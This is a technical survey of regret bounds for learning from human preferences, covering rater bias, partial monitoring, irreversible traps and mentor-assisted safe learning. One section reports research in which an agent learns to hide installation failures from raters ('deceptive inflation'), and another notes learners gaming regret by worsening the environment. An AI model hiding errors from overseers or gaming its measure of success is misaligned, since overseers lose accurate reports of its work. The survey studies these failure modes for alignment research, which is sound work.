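### How fast a learner can reach each benchmark

For K unrelated options with a Condorcet winner, the best worst-case regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. If the winner's leads over the other options are fixed, regret can grow as slowly as ln T.

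The √(KT) rate also holds for the von Neumann benchmark. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) achieves it with a simple method in which two ordinary bandit learners play against each other. One picks yₜ, the other picks zₜ, and each scores a point when its option wins. Suppose that, against the same opponents, no fixed option would have beaten either learner's average score by more than a small amount ε. The two learners' scores sum to 1, so any fixed option wins at most 1/2 + ε of the time, averaged over both learners' choices. Adversarial bandit algorithms achieve an ε of order √(K/T), again up to logarithms.

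Borda regret is harder to reduce. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2021) proves that the best rate is of order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

The rate is slower because the learner has to use a poor option to tell good ones apart. Suppose two good options tie with each other and both usually beat a poor third option, but one beats it with probability ε higher than the other. Only comparisons with the poor option can show which good one has the higher Borda score. Detecting the difference takes about 1/ε² such comparisons, and each adds a constant amount of regret because it shows the poor option. If the learner doesn't identify the better option, it may lose about ε in each of T rounds. The two amounts of regret, about 1/ε² and εT, are equal when ε is about T^(−1/3), and both are then about T^(2/3).

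A simple method gets the same dependence on T. The learner compares random pairs for about T^(2/3) rounds to estimate the Borda scores to within about T^(−1/3), then shows only the option with the highest estimated score.

A √T bound against a von Neumann winner therefore doesn't improve on a T^(2/3) bound against the Borda winner. In the newsletter example, a learner with the √T bound may converge to a lottery whose Borda regret keeps growing.

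### Pooling people who want different things

When a service learns from many people, their pooled answers can favor an option that is worse on average, even if the pooled preferences contain no cycle. Suppose a site has to choose one page layout for everyone. Sixty percent of readers prefer the plain layout to large print by 2 units of utility. The other 40%, who find small text hard to read, prefer large print by 10. On average, the plain layout is worse by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 units.

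Each reader answers according to the logistic link. Readers in the larger group choose the plain layout 88.1% of the time, and those in the smaller group almost never do. The plain layout wins 0.6 × 88.1% = 52.8% of the pooled comparisons. A learner that fits one utility to these answers estimates that the plain layout is better by 0.11. With only two options, the plain layout is also the Condorcet, Borda and von Neumann winner. If the site always shows the plain layout, it has zero regret against all three benchmarks, but its readers lose an average of 2.8 units of utility per round.

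The problem is that a single answer can't fully show how strongly a reader feels. Where the link function is flat, a preference of 10 counts hardly more than a preference of 5. Readers reveal more about the strength of their preferences when they answer more erratically. If all the utilities in the example were a hundred times smaller, the link would be almost a straight line over their range, the plain layout would win only 49.3% of the time, and the pooled answers would favor large print, as they should.

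More answers of the same kind do not help. If each reader answers once, a population in which every reader prefers the plain layout by 0.11 produces the same pooled win rate as the divided population, so no algorithm can tell the two apart. Asking each reader twice would separate them, because the two answers would agree about 50% of the time in the uniform population and 87% of the time in the divided one. The site could then detect the two groups, and if it could also recognize their members, it could give each group its own layout. It would still have trouble measuring the strength of the smaller group's preference, because preferences of 5 and 10 both produce nearly unanimous answers.

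Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but that the learner can't observe, including who is answering. They proved that standard preference learning from data with hidden context ranks the options by their Borda scores. A company that trains a language model on pooled comparisons is therefore implicitly using the Borda benchmark, and the ranking can depend on which other responses were in the comparisons. They propose estimating a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number, because a wide distribution can show that people disagree about the response.

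*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much pooling can lower average utility. It defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method learns. In the layout example, if each group's less preferred layout is worth zero, large print averages 4 and the plain layout averages 1.2, so the ratio is 3.3.

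Their bounds depend on β, which measures how sharply people's answers follow their utilities. In the layout example, β is 10 when utilities are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. When β is large, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a von Neumann winner among a language model's policies, achieves this bound. The usual methods, which fit a single utility to everyone's answers, have a distortion of at least about β. If training also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, the distortion of these usual methods can grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on which pairs people compared.

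The von Neumann benchmark therefore has a better worst case than a single fitted utility when people disagree, but the guarantee is still weak. At β = 20, it allows a policy that delivers about a tenth of the achievable average utility, and such a policy would still have low regret against that benchmark.

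## Bias that persists and facts the feedback cannot reveal

In the page-layout example, a divided population and a uniform one gave the same pooled answers, so no algorithm could tell which layout was better for readers. The same reasoning applies to biases that never fade. If two possible states of the world produce the same feedback but have different best choices, every learner has regret of order T in at least one of them.

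### Two worlds with the same answers

Suppose an assistant can give either of two answers to a common question, and one is better for users by 1 unit of utility. Raters compare the two and prefer the first 60% of the time. In world 1, the first answer is better, and unbiased raters would choose it 73% of the time under the logistic link, so these raters have a bias of 13 percentage points against it. In world 2, the second answer is better, and unbiased raters would choose the first only 27% of the time, so these raters have a bias of 33 points in favor of the first.

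The impossibility argument has three premises.

1. Whatever the learner does, the feedback has the same distribution in both worlds.
2. No option is close to the best in both worlds.
3. The learner has no other information about which world it is in.

The learner has seen no feedback when it makes its first choice, so that choice can't depend on which world it is in. By premise 1, the first feedback it receives has the same distribution in both worlds, so its second choice does too, and so on for every later round. If the learner gives the first answer in a fraction q of all rounds, it loses 1 − q per round in world 1 and q per round in world 2. These losses add up to 1 for any q, so regret averaged over the two worlds is 0.5 per round, or 5,000 after 10,000 rounds. Regret must therefore be at least that high in at least one of the worlds.

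A learner that trusts the raters has zero regret in world 1 and a regret of 10,000 in world 2. Someone who considers world 1 nine times as likely as world 2 has good reason to trust them, but expected regret is still 0.1 per round, and no amount of feedback changes the odds.

Premise 2 requires more than that the two worlds have different best options. If a third answer is only 0.1 worse than the best in each world, the learner can always give that answer and lose 0.1 per round. Regret is still of order T, but a fifth of what the learner would lose by guessing.

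Premise 1 requires a bias large enough to make the worlds look alike. If the raters' bias never exceeds 5 percentage points, an observed win rate of 60% means a true rate of at least 55%, so the first answer must be better. With a bias this small, it is unclear which answer is better only when the observed rate is between 45% and 55%.

Shi and colleagues use a pair of worlds like this to prove that regret must grow with the total bias. In both worlds, every label is a fair coin flip, and the only difference is which of two actions has the higher true win rate. Over 10,000 episodes, a total probability shift of 1,000 can hide a win-rate difference of 0.1, which results in an average regret of 500 across the two worlds.

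Some models of rater bias have this symmetry. *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits* (Tang, Zhou and Huang, 2025) studies a model in which each rater reports the true preference with probability η and the opposite otherwise. The 60% in the example fits raters with η = 0.72 in world 1 and η = 0.28 in world 2. In general, reversing every true preference and replacing each η with 1 − η leaves the probability of every answer unchanged.

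If the learner knows each rater's η, average regret goes to zero even when raters are usually wrong, because the learner can reverse their answers. The regret bound of Tang and colleagues divides by an average of (2η − 1)², which is 0.64 for η = 0.9 or 0.1, but only 0.04 for η = 0.6 or 0.4. At η = 0.5, the answers contain no information.

When η is unknown, their algorithm alternates between estimating the preferences and estimating the raters' reliability. The abstract claims regret of the same order "with a bounded error", but the theorem doesn't guarantee that this error goes to zero. The error depends on how often the true preferences fall outside the algorithm's approximate confidence intervals. No algorithm can rule out the reversed world without a further assumption, for example that most raters are right more often than wrong.

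### Undetectable bias that does no harm

An undetected bias doesn't always cause regret. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who tries several options and sometimes misjudges whether they worked. The user recognizes a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that works with probability μ therefore seems to work with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). The observing system sees only which options the user picks.

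They prove that this user chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the options really worked at the perceived rates, provided both start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. Watching the choices therefore can never reveal the bias. But whenever u is greater than v, the perceived rates put the options in the correct order, so a system that takes the user to be unbiased still learns which option is best. For example, if u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, options that work 80% and 50% of the time seem to work 78% and 60% of the time. If u = 0.3 and v = 0.9, the same options seem to work 42% and 60% of the time, and the system learns the wrong one.

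This model applies the same distortion to every option, so it doesn't cover cases like the misleading headline on article A.

### Which kinds of partial feedback are enough

Partial monitoring is the general theory of learning from feedback that may not show the learner its own loss. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) describes a game with finitely many actions and outcomes. In each round, the learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. One table gives the loss for each pair of action and outcome, and another gives the feedback. The learner knows both tables but sees only the feedback. Regret compares the learner's loss with that of the best single action.

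Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, use a simple spam filter as an example.

| Action | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark as spam | 0 | 1 | None |
| Let through | 1 | 0 | None |
| Say "don't know" | c | c | Whether it was spam |

With only the first two actions, the filter learns nothing, and the two-world argument applies. The third action incurs a loss of c and reveals the truth. In the theory, how much this helps depends on whether the learner can estimate the loss differences between actions, and how much loss it must incur to do so.

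Each action is best for some range of outcome probabilities, and two actions are neighbors if their ranges share a border. The game is **globally observable** if, for any neighbors a and b, there are numbers v(k, s), one for each action k and each feedback symbol s it can produce, such that for every outcome

Σ v(k, symbol that k produces) = loss of a − loss of b, summed over all actions k.

The learner can then estimate the difference between a and b by trying all the actions and taking a suitably weighted average of these numbers. When a and b are the first two spam actions, v is −1 if "don't know" reveals spam, 1 if it reveals legitimate mail, and 0 for the other two actions. The game is **locally observable** if each such sum needs only a, b and any other actions that are also best wherever a and b tie for best.

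| Type of game | Condition | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | 0 |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T |

These rates omit logarithmic factors, and no finite game has a rate between them, such as T^0.6 or T^0.9. Bartók and colleagues proved the classification for all finite games with random outcomes and for most games in which an adversary chooses the outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári settled the remaining cases and corrected errors in the earlier proofs.

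The spam filter problem can be any of the four types. It is hopeless without the third action, saying "don't know", and trivial if that action's loss, c, is 0. If c is between 0 and 0.5, regret is of order √T. The filter is least certain when spam and legitimate mail are about equally common. A guess then loses about 0.5 per message, so saying "don't know" loses no more than guessing. If c = 0.8, saying "don't know" loses 0.3 more than a guess, so the filter has to accept extra loss to get information. Regret is then of order T^(2/3), as it is for a dueling learner that has to show a poor option to tell two good ones apart.

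If the feedback is the learner's own loss, as in a bandit problem, the game is always locally observable. When the learner sees only a rating or a click instead of the user's loss, persistent bias can make the problem hopeless.

Feedback can be nearly complete and still not show which action is better. In one of the games described by Bartók and colleagues, the first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, depending on the outcome, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The feedback identifies each of the first four outcomes but does not distinguish the last two. Suppose the second outcome, in which the first action is better by 3, occurs 55% of the time. If the fifth outcome occurs the other 45% of the time, the first action is better by 0.3 on average. If the sixth occurs instead, the second action is better by 0.6. The lowest average regret a learner can guarantee in both cases is 0.2 per round,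 which it achieves by choosing the first action a third of the time.

After every round, the feedback shows this learner which action would have been better, but not by how much. As with the page layout, the learner therefore can't determine which action is better on average.

When a finite game isn't globally observable, there are always two sets of outcome probabilities that produce the same feedback but have different best actions. So in finite games, regret of order T is unavoidable only where the two-world argument applies. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends local and global observability to linear models. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives the same rates of √T, T^(2/3) and T for linear games whose outcomes need not be random.

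### Ratings that follow earlier ratings

In some problems, the feedback differs between the two worlds but contains too little information to tell them apart. This can happen when people see earlier ratings before giving their own. *Bandit Learning with Biased Human Feedback* (Tang and Ho, 2019) studies a platform where each item gives users a good experience with an unknown probability θ, its quality. Each user rates the item up or down, influenced by their own experience and the item's past ratings.

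In the first of Tang and Ho's two models, past ratings influence new ones only through their average, ρ. For example, the probability of a positive rating might be 0.5θ + 0.5ρ, where θ is the true quality. If ρ is below θ, new ratings are better than the average and pull it up, and if ρ is above θ, they pull it down, so the average converges to θ. Other forms of influence can make the average converge to a different value, but a platform that knows the form can calculate θ from it. Tang and Ho prove that an optimistic algorithm then has sublinear regret, as long as any change in the average shifts the probability of a positive rating by a smaller amount.

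Learning is very slow when past ratings strongly influence new ones. If users give past ratings 90% of the weight, halving the error in the estimated quality takes about 1,000 times as many ratings, instead of four times as many. The regret bound then grows like (ln T)⁵ instead of ln T. For T = 1 million rounds, (ln T)⁵ is about 500,000 before multiplying by any constants.

In the second model, users also consider how many ratings an item already has. A user treats their own experience as worth m ratings, so with n past ratings, the probability of a positive one is

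(mθ + nρ) / (m + n).

If m = 5, the user's own experience has half the weight after 5 ratings, 5% after 95 and 0.5% after 995. The average still converges, but its limit depends on luck in the early ratings. For an item with θ = 0.6, the limit has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.2. An item with θ = 0.4 has the same spread around 0.4, and ends up with a higher average than the better item about 24% of the time.

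Collecting these ratings is equivalent to drawing one random number around θ, then flipping a coin for each rating that lands heads with that probability. More ratings give a more precise estimate of the number, but it remains a single noisy draw. Tang and Ho prove that no algorithm can have sublinear regret in this model.

A small sample of ratings might not be enough to tell the two models apart. In the first, each user's own experience keeps a fixed share of the weight, so every new rating adds information. In the second, that share shrinks so fast that even infinitely many ratings contain only a finite amount of information about quality.

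The platform can avoid the problem by hiding past ratings from some users, who Tang and Ho assume will report their own experience without bias. If the platform hides the ratings from the first T^α users, for some α between 0 and 1, and then settles on one item, the regret bound is of order T^(1−α/2), ignoring logarithms. With a million users, hiding the ratings from the first 10,000 gives a bound of order 10,000. Tang and Ho describe this as a toy example, and real users may have seen ratings elsewhere.

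### Separating the worlds

Hiding past ratings works because it makes the feedback differ between the two worlds. Changing how the system presents options can do the same when the bias depends on presentation. For example, randomly perturbing rankings can cancel position bias. But article A's headline moves with the article, so reordering the page doesn't remove the headline's effect.

*On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) applies this idea to hiring committees that favor people similar to their existing members. A group's observed value is its true value times a factor that rises with the group's share of past hires. Suppose two groups have true values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the factor equals the share. If the second group has 80% of the hires, its observed value is 0.32 and the first group's is 0.12. UCB, a standard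 optimistic bandit algorithm, can keep choosing the second group, and the paper proves that UCB's regret can grow in proportion to T.

If the learner chooses the groups in turn, their shares become equal and the observed values approach 0.3 and 0.2, which are in the right order. The algorithm of Faw and colleagues takes the groups in turn and drops one once its average is clearly lower. Its regret grows only like ln T, even without access to the true values or the factor. However, if the factor equals the share, the bound contains (15K)² for K groups, which is 900 for two groups and 22,500 for ten. The theorem also requires a long enough horizon and a factor that depends on a group's share in the same way for every group. If a committee undervalues one group at every share, taking turns doesn't correct the bias.

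A learner that knows the form of a bias can sometimes estimate its size. In *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022) study linear utilities and evaluations with a bias that depends on a sensitive attribute, such as group membership. Their algorithm estimates the bias and corrects for it. Its worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, which they prove is essentially the best possible rate for some sets of options. Without the bias, it would be of order √T. To estimate such a bias, the learner needs options that let it separate the bias from utility. If all thorough articles came from one publisher, the learner could not tell from their ratings alone whether readers valued thoroughness or favored the publisher.

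With trusted labels, the learner can tell the worlds apart directly. In the example with two answers, suppose a few careful experts compare them without bias and prefer the better one 73% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of 29 such comparisons is right with at least 95% probability. A learner that commits to this majority never corrects a wrong decision, so its expected regret can still be as high as 0.05 per round. With 130 comparisons, the probability of error falls below one in a million, so expected regret over a million rounds is at most 1, excluding the cost of the labels.

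A few labels are enough here only because the two answers are the same each time and the gap is large. With many questions, the experts' labels must cover the kinds of questions on which the ordinary raters' bias could change the best answer. The experts must also not share that bias. If both groups mistake a confident tone for accuracy, the experts' labels will repeat the original 60%.

Later outcomes can also help if their probabilities differ between the worlds. Whether a program still runs the next day is evidence about an installation that a user approved too early. The learner must be able to tell which of its choices led to the outcome, and the outcome must not have the same bias as the original feedback. For example, return visits may be a poor check on misleading headlines, because the headlines themselves may bring readers back.

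Some tests for bias require deliberately giving the user bad results. Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which a user who already trusts an option tends to perceive its failures as successes. They prove that such a user can, with positive probability, stay with a worse option forever. To detect this bias, the system makes the option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it, so after enough failures, a single choice can identify the bias with high probability.

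This test works only if the biased user is already confident enough in the option. It can also fail for the fixed kind of misperception described earlier. If v = 0, biased and unbiased users both recognize every forced failure, so the failures can't be used to tell them apart. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether just watching a user's choices could identify confirmation bias.

### Raters who see only part of the work

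Even when raters correctly judge everything they see, the learner may be unable to tell which of two possible worlds it is in, because the raters don't see some of what the system does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes reinforcement learning from human feedback when raters have only a partial view. In its model, raters form beliefs about what the system did and compare the expected utilities under those beliefs, with the usual logistic errors.

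In one example, an agent installs software and raters see only a log. The agent can skip a second package, try to install it normally, which produces an error message if it fails, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. If the log doesn't mention the package, raters can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If raters rarely suspect hidden failures, they rate such logs too highly, so the agent learns to suppress errors.

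A standard learner, which assumes that raters see everything, finds the policy that looks best to them, even with unlimited data. If this policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best, Lang and colleagues prove that the learned policy has at least one of two faults. Compared with the truly best policy, it may lead raters to overestimate its work by more, which they call deceptive inflation. Or it may give up real value so that raters underestimate its work less, which they call overjustification. An agent that fills the log with details nobody wants, just to prove that an installation succeeded, is an example of overjustification. (The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to raters.)

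A learner can do better if it knows what raters believe when they see each log. Suppose a log shows a successful installation, and raters think there is a 90% chance that the agent used normal logging and a 10% chance that it suppressed errors. Even then, their comparisons reveal only the average utility under those beliefs, say 5. Both kinds of installation could be worth 5, but normal logging could instead be worth 4 and error suppression 14, since 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 14 = 5. In the second case, the best policy suppresses errors.

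Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. It consists of all changes to the utilities that average to zero under the raters' beliefs for every possible observation. They also assume that the total utility of a sequence of events is the sum of the utilities of its individual states, which rules out some of these changes. This assumption removes the ambiguity completely in their example with excessive logging, so the comparisons determine the best policy there, but some ambiguity remains in the example with suppressed errors.

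Lang and colleagues used simulated raters to test a learner that knew the raters' beliefs, running it on two versions of each example. It found the best policy in three of the four tests, while the standard learner found it in none. They acknowledge that one of the three successes was luck, because their theory showed that the feedback was still ambiguous. They also construct a case where some utilities that fit the feedback perfectly lead to a worse policy than doing what looks best to raters.

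In practice, a company would have to estimate what its raters believe. If there is no ambiguity and the estimate is slightly wrong, the error in the inferred utilities is at most proportional to the error in the estimate. This limits the average loss, but collecting more comparisons won't eliminate it if the belief model stays wrong. Lang and colleagues suggest combining cheap ratings based on a partial view with some expensive ratings based on a full view, which are a form of trusted label.

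### Wrong models of how people choose

All these methods rely on a model of how preferences lead to choices. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a wrong model can lead to wrong conclusions about preferences, and that a learner can't infer both the model and the preferences from behavior without further assumptions. With the two answers, for example, raters who like the first and usually choose what they like behave the same as raters who like the second and usually choose what they dislike.

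Comparisons are easier to give than ratings, but they can also be biased. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) finds that learning from unbiased comparisons can require less data than learning from ratings. This advantage disappears when comparisons and ratings have similar bias and uncertainty.

A learner with a wrong model of human feedback may rank individual answers correctly and still incur regret when it chooses between policies. Suppose answers can have utilities of 0, 0.5 or 1, but people compare them as if the utilities were squared, giving 0, 0.25 and 1. A learner that doesn't account for this still ranks the three answers correctly. Suppose it must then choose between a cautious policy, which always gives the middle answer, and a bold one, which gives the best answer 45% of the time and the worst otherwise. The cautious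 policy has the higher expected utility, 0.5 compared with 0.45. But the learner estimates these values as 0.25 and 0.45, so it chooses the bold policy and loses 0.05 per round, however many comparisons people make.

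## What a small average can hide

Even with honest feedback and the right benchmark, average regret can fall toward zero while a system does serious harm. If the loss in each round is at most 1, an average regret of 0.01 over a million rounds could mean a loss of 0.01 in every round, or 10,000 complete failures and 990,000 perfect rounds. The difference matters a great deal for medical advice, though hardly at all for film recommendations.

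A regret bound also does not control when the failures happen. Suppose a theorem caps regret after t rounds at √t, for every t. A learner could be perfect for 999,000 rounds and then fail completely in each of the next 1,000 without exceeding the cap.

### Putting a price on disaster

One response is to give disasters a very low utility, so that they add to regret in proportion to their harm. This makes the bounds much weaker. With R‖w⋆‖ = 1 and α = 0.5, the learning term of the coactive bound is 4/√T, which reaches 0.01 after 160,000 rounds. If the possibility of a disaster raises R‖w⋆‖ to 10,000, the required number of rounds grows by the square of that factor, to 1.6 × 10¹³. A service with a billion rounds a day would need 44 years to run that many. Even then, an average of 0.01 allows one loss of 10,000 in every million rounds, or 16 million such losses over the 44 years.

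The newer bounds that don't grow with T are better, but they still don't rule out disasters. With ten features, α = 0.5 and vectors of length at most 1, Sakaue's cap on total regret is 320. Multiplying all utilities by 10,000 raises the cap to 3.2 million, which allows 320 disasters with a regret of 10,000 each.

### When an early choice spoils the later rounds

These calculations assume that a bad round does not affect later ones. Suppose the reader of the three articles sees article A on the first day, decides the site is shallow, and cancels for good. Every option is then worth zero in every later round. The site's regret is 0.52 in the first round and zero after that, so its average regret over 10,000 rounds is 0.00005. If the site had shown article C from the start, the reader would have stayed and received a total utility of 11,200 instead of 0.6.

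Standard regret does not count this loss because it compares options within each round as it occurred. The coactive theorem holds for any sequence of contexts, including one that the learner's own choices have made worse.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret to fix this. Let uₜ(y₁, …, yₜ) be the utility in round t when the learner has presented y₁ to yₜ. Compared with a fixed option y, the two measures are

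Standard regret = Σ [uₜ(y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, y) − uₜ(y₁, …, yₜ)],

Policy regret = Σ [uₜ(y, …, y) − uₜ(y₁, …, yₜ)].

Standard regret compares the learner with one that switches to y in round t, while the user still reacts to the learner's actual earlier choices. Policy regret compares the learner with one that has shown the user only y from the beginning. In the example, policy regret against article C is about 11,199.

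A learner can lower its standard regret by making things worse. Arora and colleagues describe a case where the environment always responds to a certain action by making every option equally bad in the next round. If the learner finds that action and keeps repeating it, its regret stops growing, because no other option would have done better in those rounds. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise argues that standard regret has no natural interpretation when the other side adapts to the learner.

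Policy regret is a better measure, but no learner can keep it sublinear against every possible user. For any learner, there is a possible user who leaves for good on seeing the option that the learner is most likely to present first. With three options, this user leaves at the first step with probability at least 1/3, so the learner's expected policy regret is of order T.

Guarantees become possible if users forget. Suppose the utility in each round depends on the current option and on the last m options before it. Arora and colleagues take any bandit algorithm and have it present each chosen option for τ rounds in a row, then update on the average result. After the first m rounds of a batch, the user responds as if the learner had always presented that option. If the original algorithm has a regret bound of √T and utilities differ by at most 1, policy regret is at most

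√(τT) + mT/τ + τ.

With a million rounds, m = 1 and batches of 100, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, compared with 1,000 for standard regret. It grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. This result does not cover the example, because a reader's permanent cancellation affects every later round.

### A trap with two possible entrances

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example of an irreversible mistake. An assistant can maintain a database by either of two methods. The first keeps the database working, which is worth 1 per round. The second destroys it, and every later round is worth 0 whatever the assistant does. In another possible world, the effects of the two methods are swapped.

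A learner with no other information has to guess in the first round. Averaged over the two worlds, it loses half the available reward, so its regret is of order T in at least one of them, as in the two-world argument for biased feedback. Here, unlike in that argument, one trial is enough to tell the worlds apart, but a wrong guess destroys the database in that trial.

Ordinary exploration makes such traps hard to avoid. Suppose a learner uses a safe method, but in 1% of rounds it picks at random between that method and one that leads into a trap. It then has a 0.5% chance of entering the trap each round, and a less than 1% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. Kosoy observes that algorithms with sublinear regret for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

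Much of the theory avoids the problem by assuming that traps don't exist, or that the environment resets after each episode. Another approach measures each episode's regret from the state the learner is in when that episode begins. A learner that has destroyed the database then incurs no regret for that loss in any later episode.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy instead lets the learner hand individual decisions to an advisor. The learner sees what the advisor does and what happens next. The theorem assumes that the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best long-run action with at least some probability ε. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behavior, and one of them is correct.

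At intervals, the learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never takes an unsafe one. Otherwise, the learner delegates to the advisor.

In the database example, the advisor uses only the first method in one world and only the second in the other, so neither method passes the check at first. The learner delegates once, sees which method the advisor uses, and rules out the other world, after which it can act alone.

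Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ, so T = 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the number of rounds. Regret is at most of order T^(3/4), and with high probability the learner delegates on the order of T^(1/4) times. When T is a million, T^(3/4) is about 32,000 and T^(1/4) is about 32.

The constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and minor recoverable errors, the bound on average regret is about 86/T^(1/4), leaving out a further constant. It falls below the trivial limit of 1 only when T exceeds about 55 million. The bound also allows for a small chance that the learner discards the correct hypothesis because it looked unlikely for a while, and then enters a trap.

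An advisor who never does anything irreversible but chooses the best action only one time in ten can still train a learner that ends up doing better than the advisor. But the advisor must avoid traps every time, which few people can do in unfamiliar situations.

### From average risk to total risk

If a catastrophe would end the whole run, the relevant quantity is the probability of getting through every round. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore multiplies the payoffs from each round instead of adding them. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so their product is the probability of avoiding it altogether.

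The chance of surviving every round is the product of the chances of surviving each one, and it can go to zero even when total regret is sublinear. Suppose the risk per round is 1/√T over T rounds, so that average regret goes to zero as T grows. With 10,000 rounds, the risk per round is 1%, and the chance of surviving them all is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. Even a risk of 0.01% per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. For the overall risk to vanish, the learner's total regret must go to zero as T grows, so the learner must be more cautious from the start of a longer run.

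Their learner can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The learner never observes the risks, since nobody sees the true probability of an accident that did not happen. To reuse the mentor's advice, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalization, under which copying what the mentor did in a similar situation raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two situations.

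This assumption is not enough. If the learner asks in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret goes to 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is useless in the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half. When L = 1, a wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 per round in that section, but the learner's chance of surviving the whole run is roughly 0.001%.

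The positive result requires the mentor to follow one policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn, meaning that it has finite VC or Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of a class's complexity. In the VC case, the situations must also not be too concentrated. The learner keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It usually follows these weights, but it asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every past one in which the mentor took the proposed action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the risk that each mistake adds.

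Both total regret and the share of rounds with questions then go to zero, but how fast they do so depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The table is for a million rounds and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Bound on total regret | Bound on questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 373,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

In ten dimensions, the theorem allows the learner to ask the mentor in 72% of rounds and still have a chance of survival 52 percentage points below the mentor's.

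### Earning reward without a reset

A system can avoid catastrophe by refusing every request, but then it isn't useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to learners that should also earn reward. They measure regret by running the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting point. In the database example, if the learner destroys its database in the first round, the mentor's database still works, so the learner's regret grows by 1 in every later round, even if it does as well as possible without a database.

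The proof splits regret into two parts. One compares the situations the mentor and the learner end up in, and the other compares their actions in the learner's situations. If the learner's total risk of going astray is small, the first part is at most T times that risk, because going astray can lose at most 1 in each of T rounds. A total risk that goes to zero therefore gives sublinear regret. This seems to be the first such result for infinitely many possible situations and no resets.

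With n dimensions, the bound on average regret after T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. Plaut and colleagues call these rates barely sublinear when n is large and don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to recognize perfectly how similar two situations are, which remains an open problem for real systems. They suggest that starting from existing data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

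Kosoy's learner can outperform its advisor, but it needs a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The learner in the 2025 paper handles an unlimited range of situations, but the theorem only guarantees that it will do nearly as well as its mentor, and a mentor with a persistent bias will pass that bias on to the learner.

### Regret bounds as an alignment guarantee

Researchers have also debated whether regret bounds could help ensure that advanced AI systems do what people want. Much of one forum discussion was about iterated amplification, a research agenda proposed by Paul Christiano. In iterated amplification, an overseer combines many calls to a model to handle tasks that one call could not, then trains the model on the subtasks that arise.

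The tasks change as the model improves, so results on a fixed set of test cases would soon be out of date. Under an online guarantee, a model that keeps training on the tasks it is given does nearly as well on average as the best model in some comparison class, whatever the sequence of tasks. Showing that the class contains a good enough model still requires a separate argument.

Christiano applies such a guarantee to testing, where the overseer repeatedly searches for an input on which a new model would behave badly. If 10% of the searches go wrong, that effort is wasted, but this is very different from the model behaving badly on 10% of inputs. Good average performance at testing could therefore help establish that a model is safe in the worst case.

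A critic objected that a regret bound leaves room for long runs of failure. If a model's regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, the model can answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without exceeding it. Christiano agreed, and replied that the overseer could run the test 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny fraction of training.

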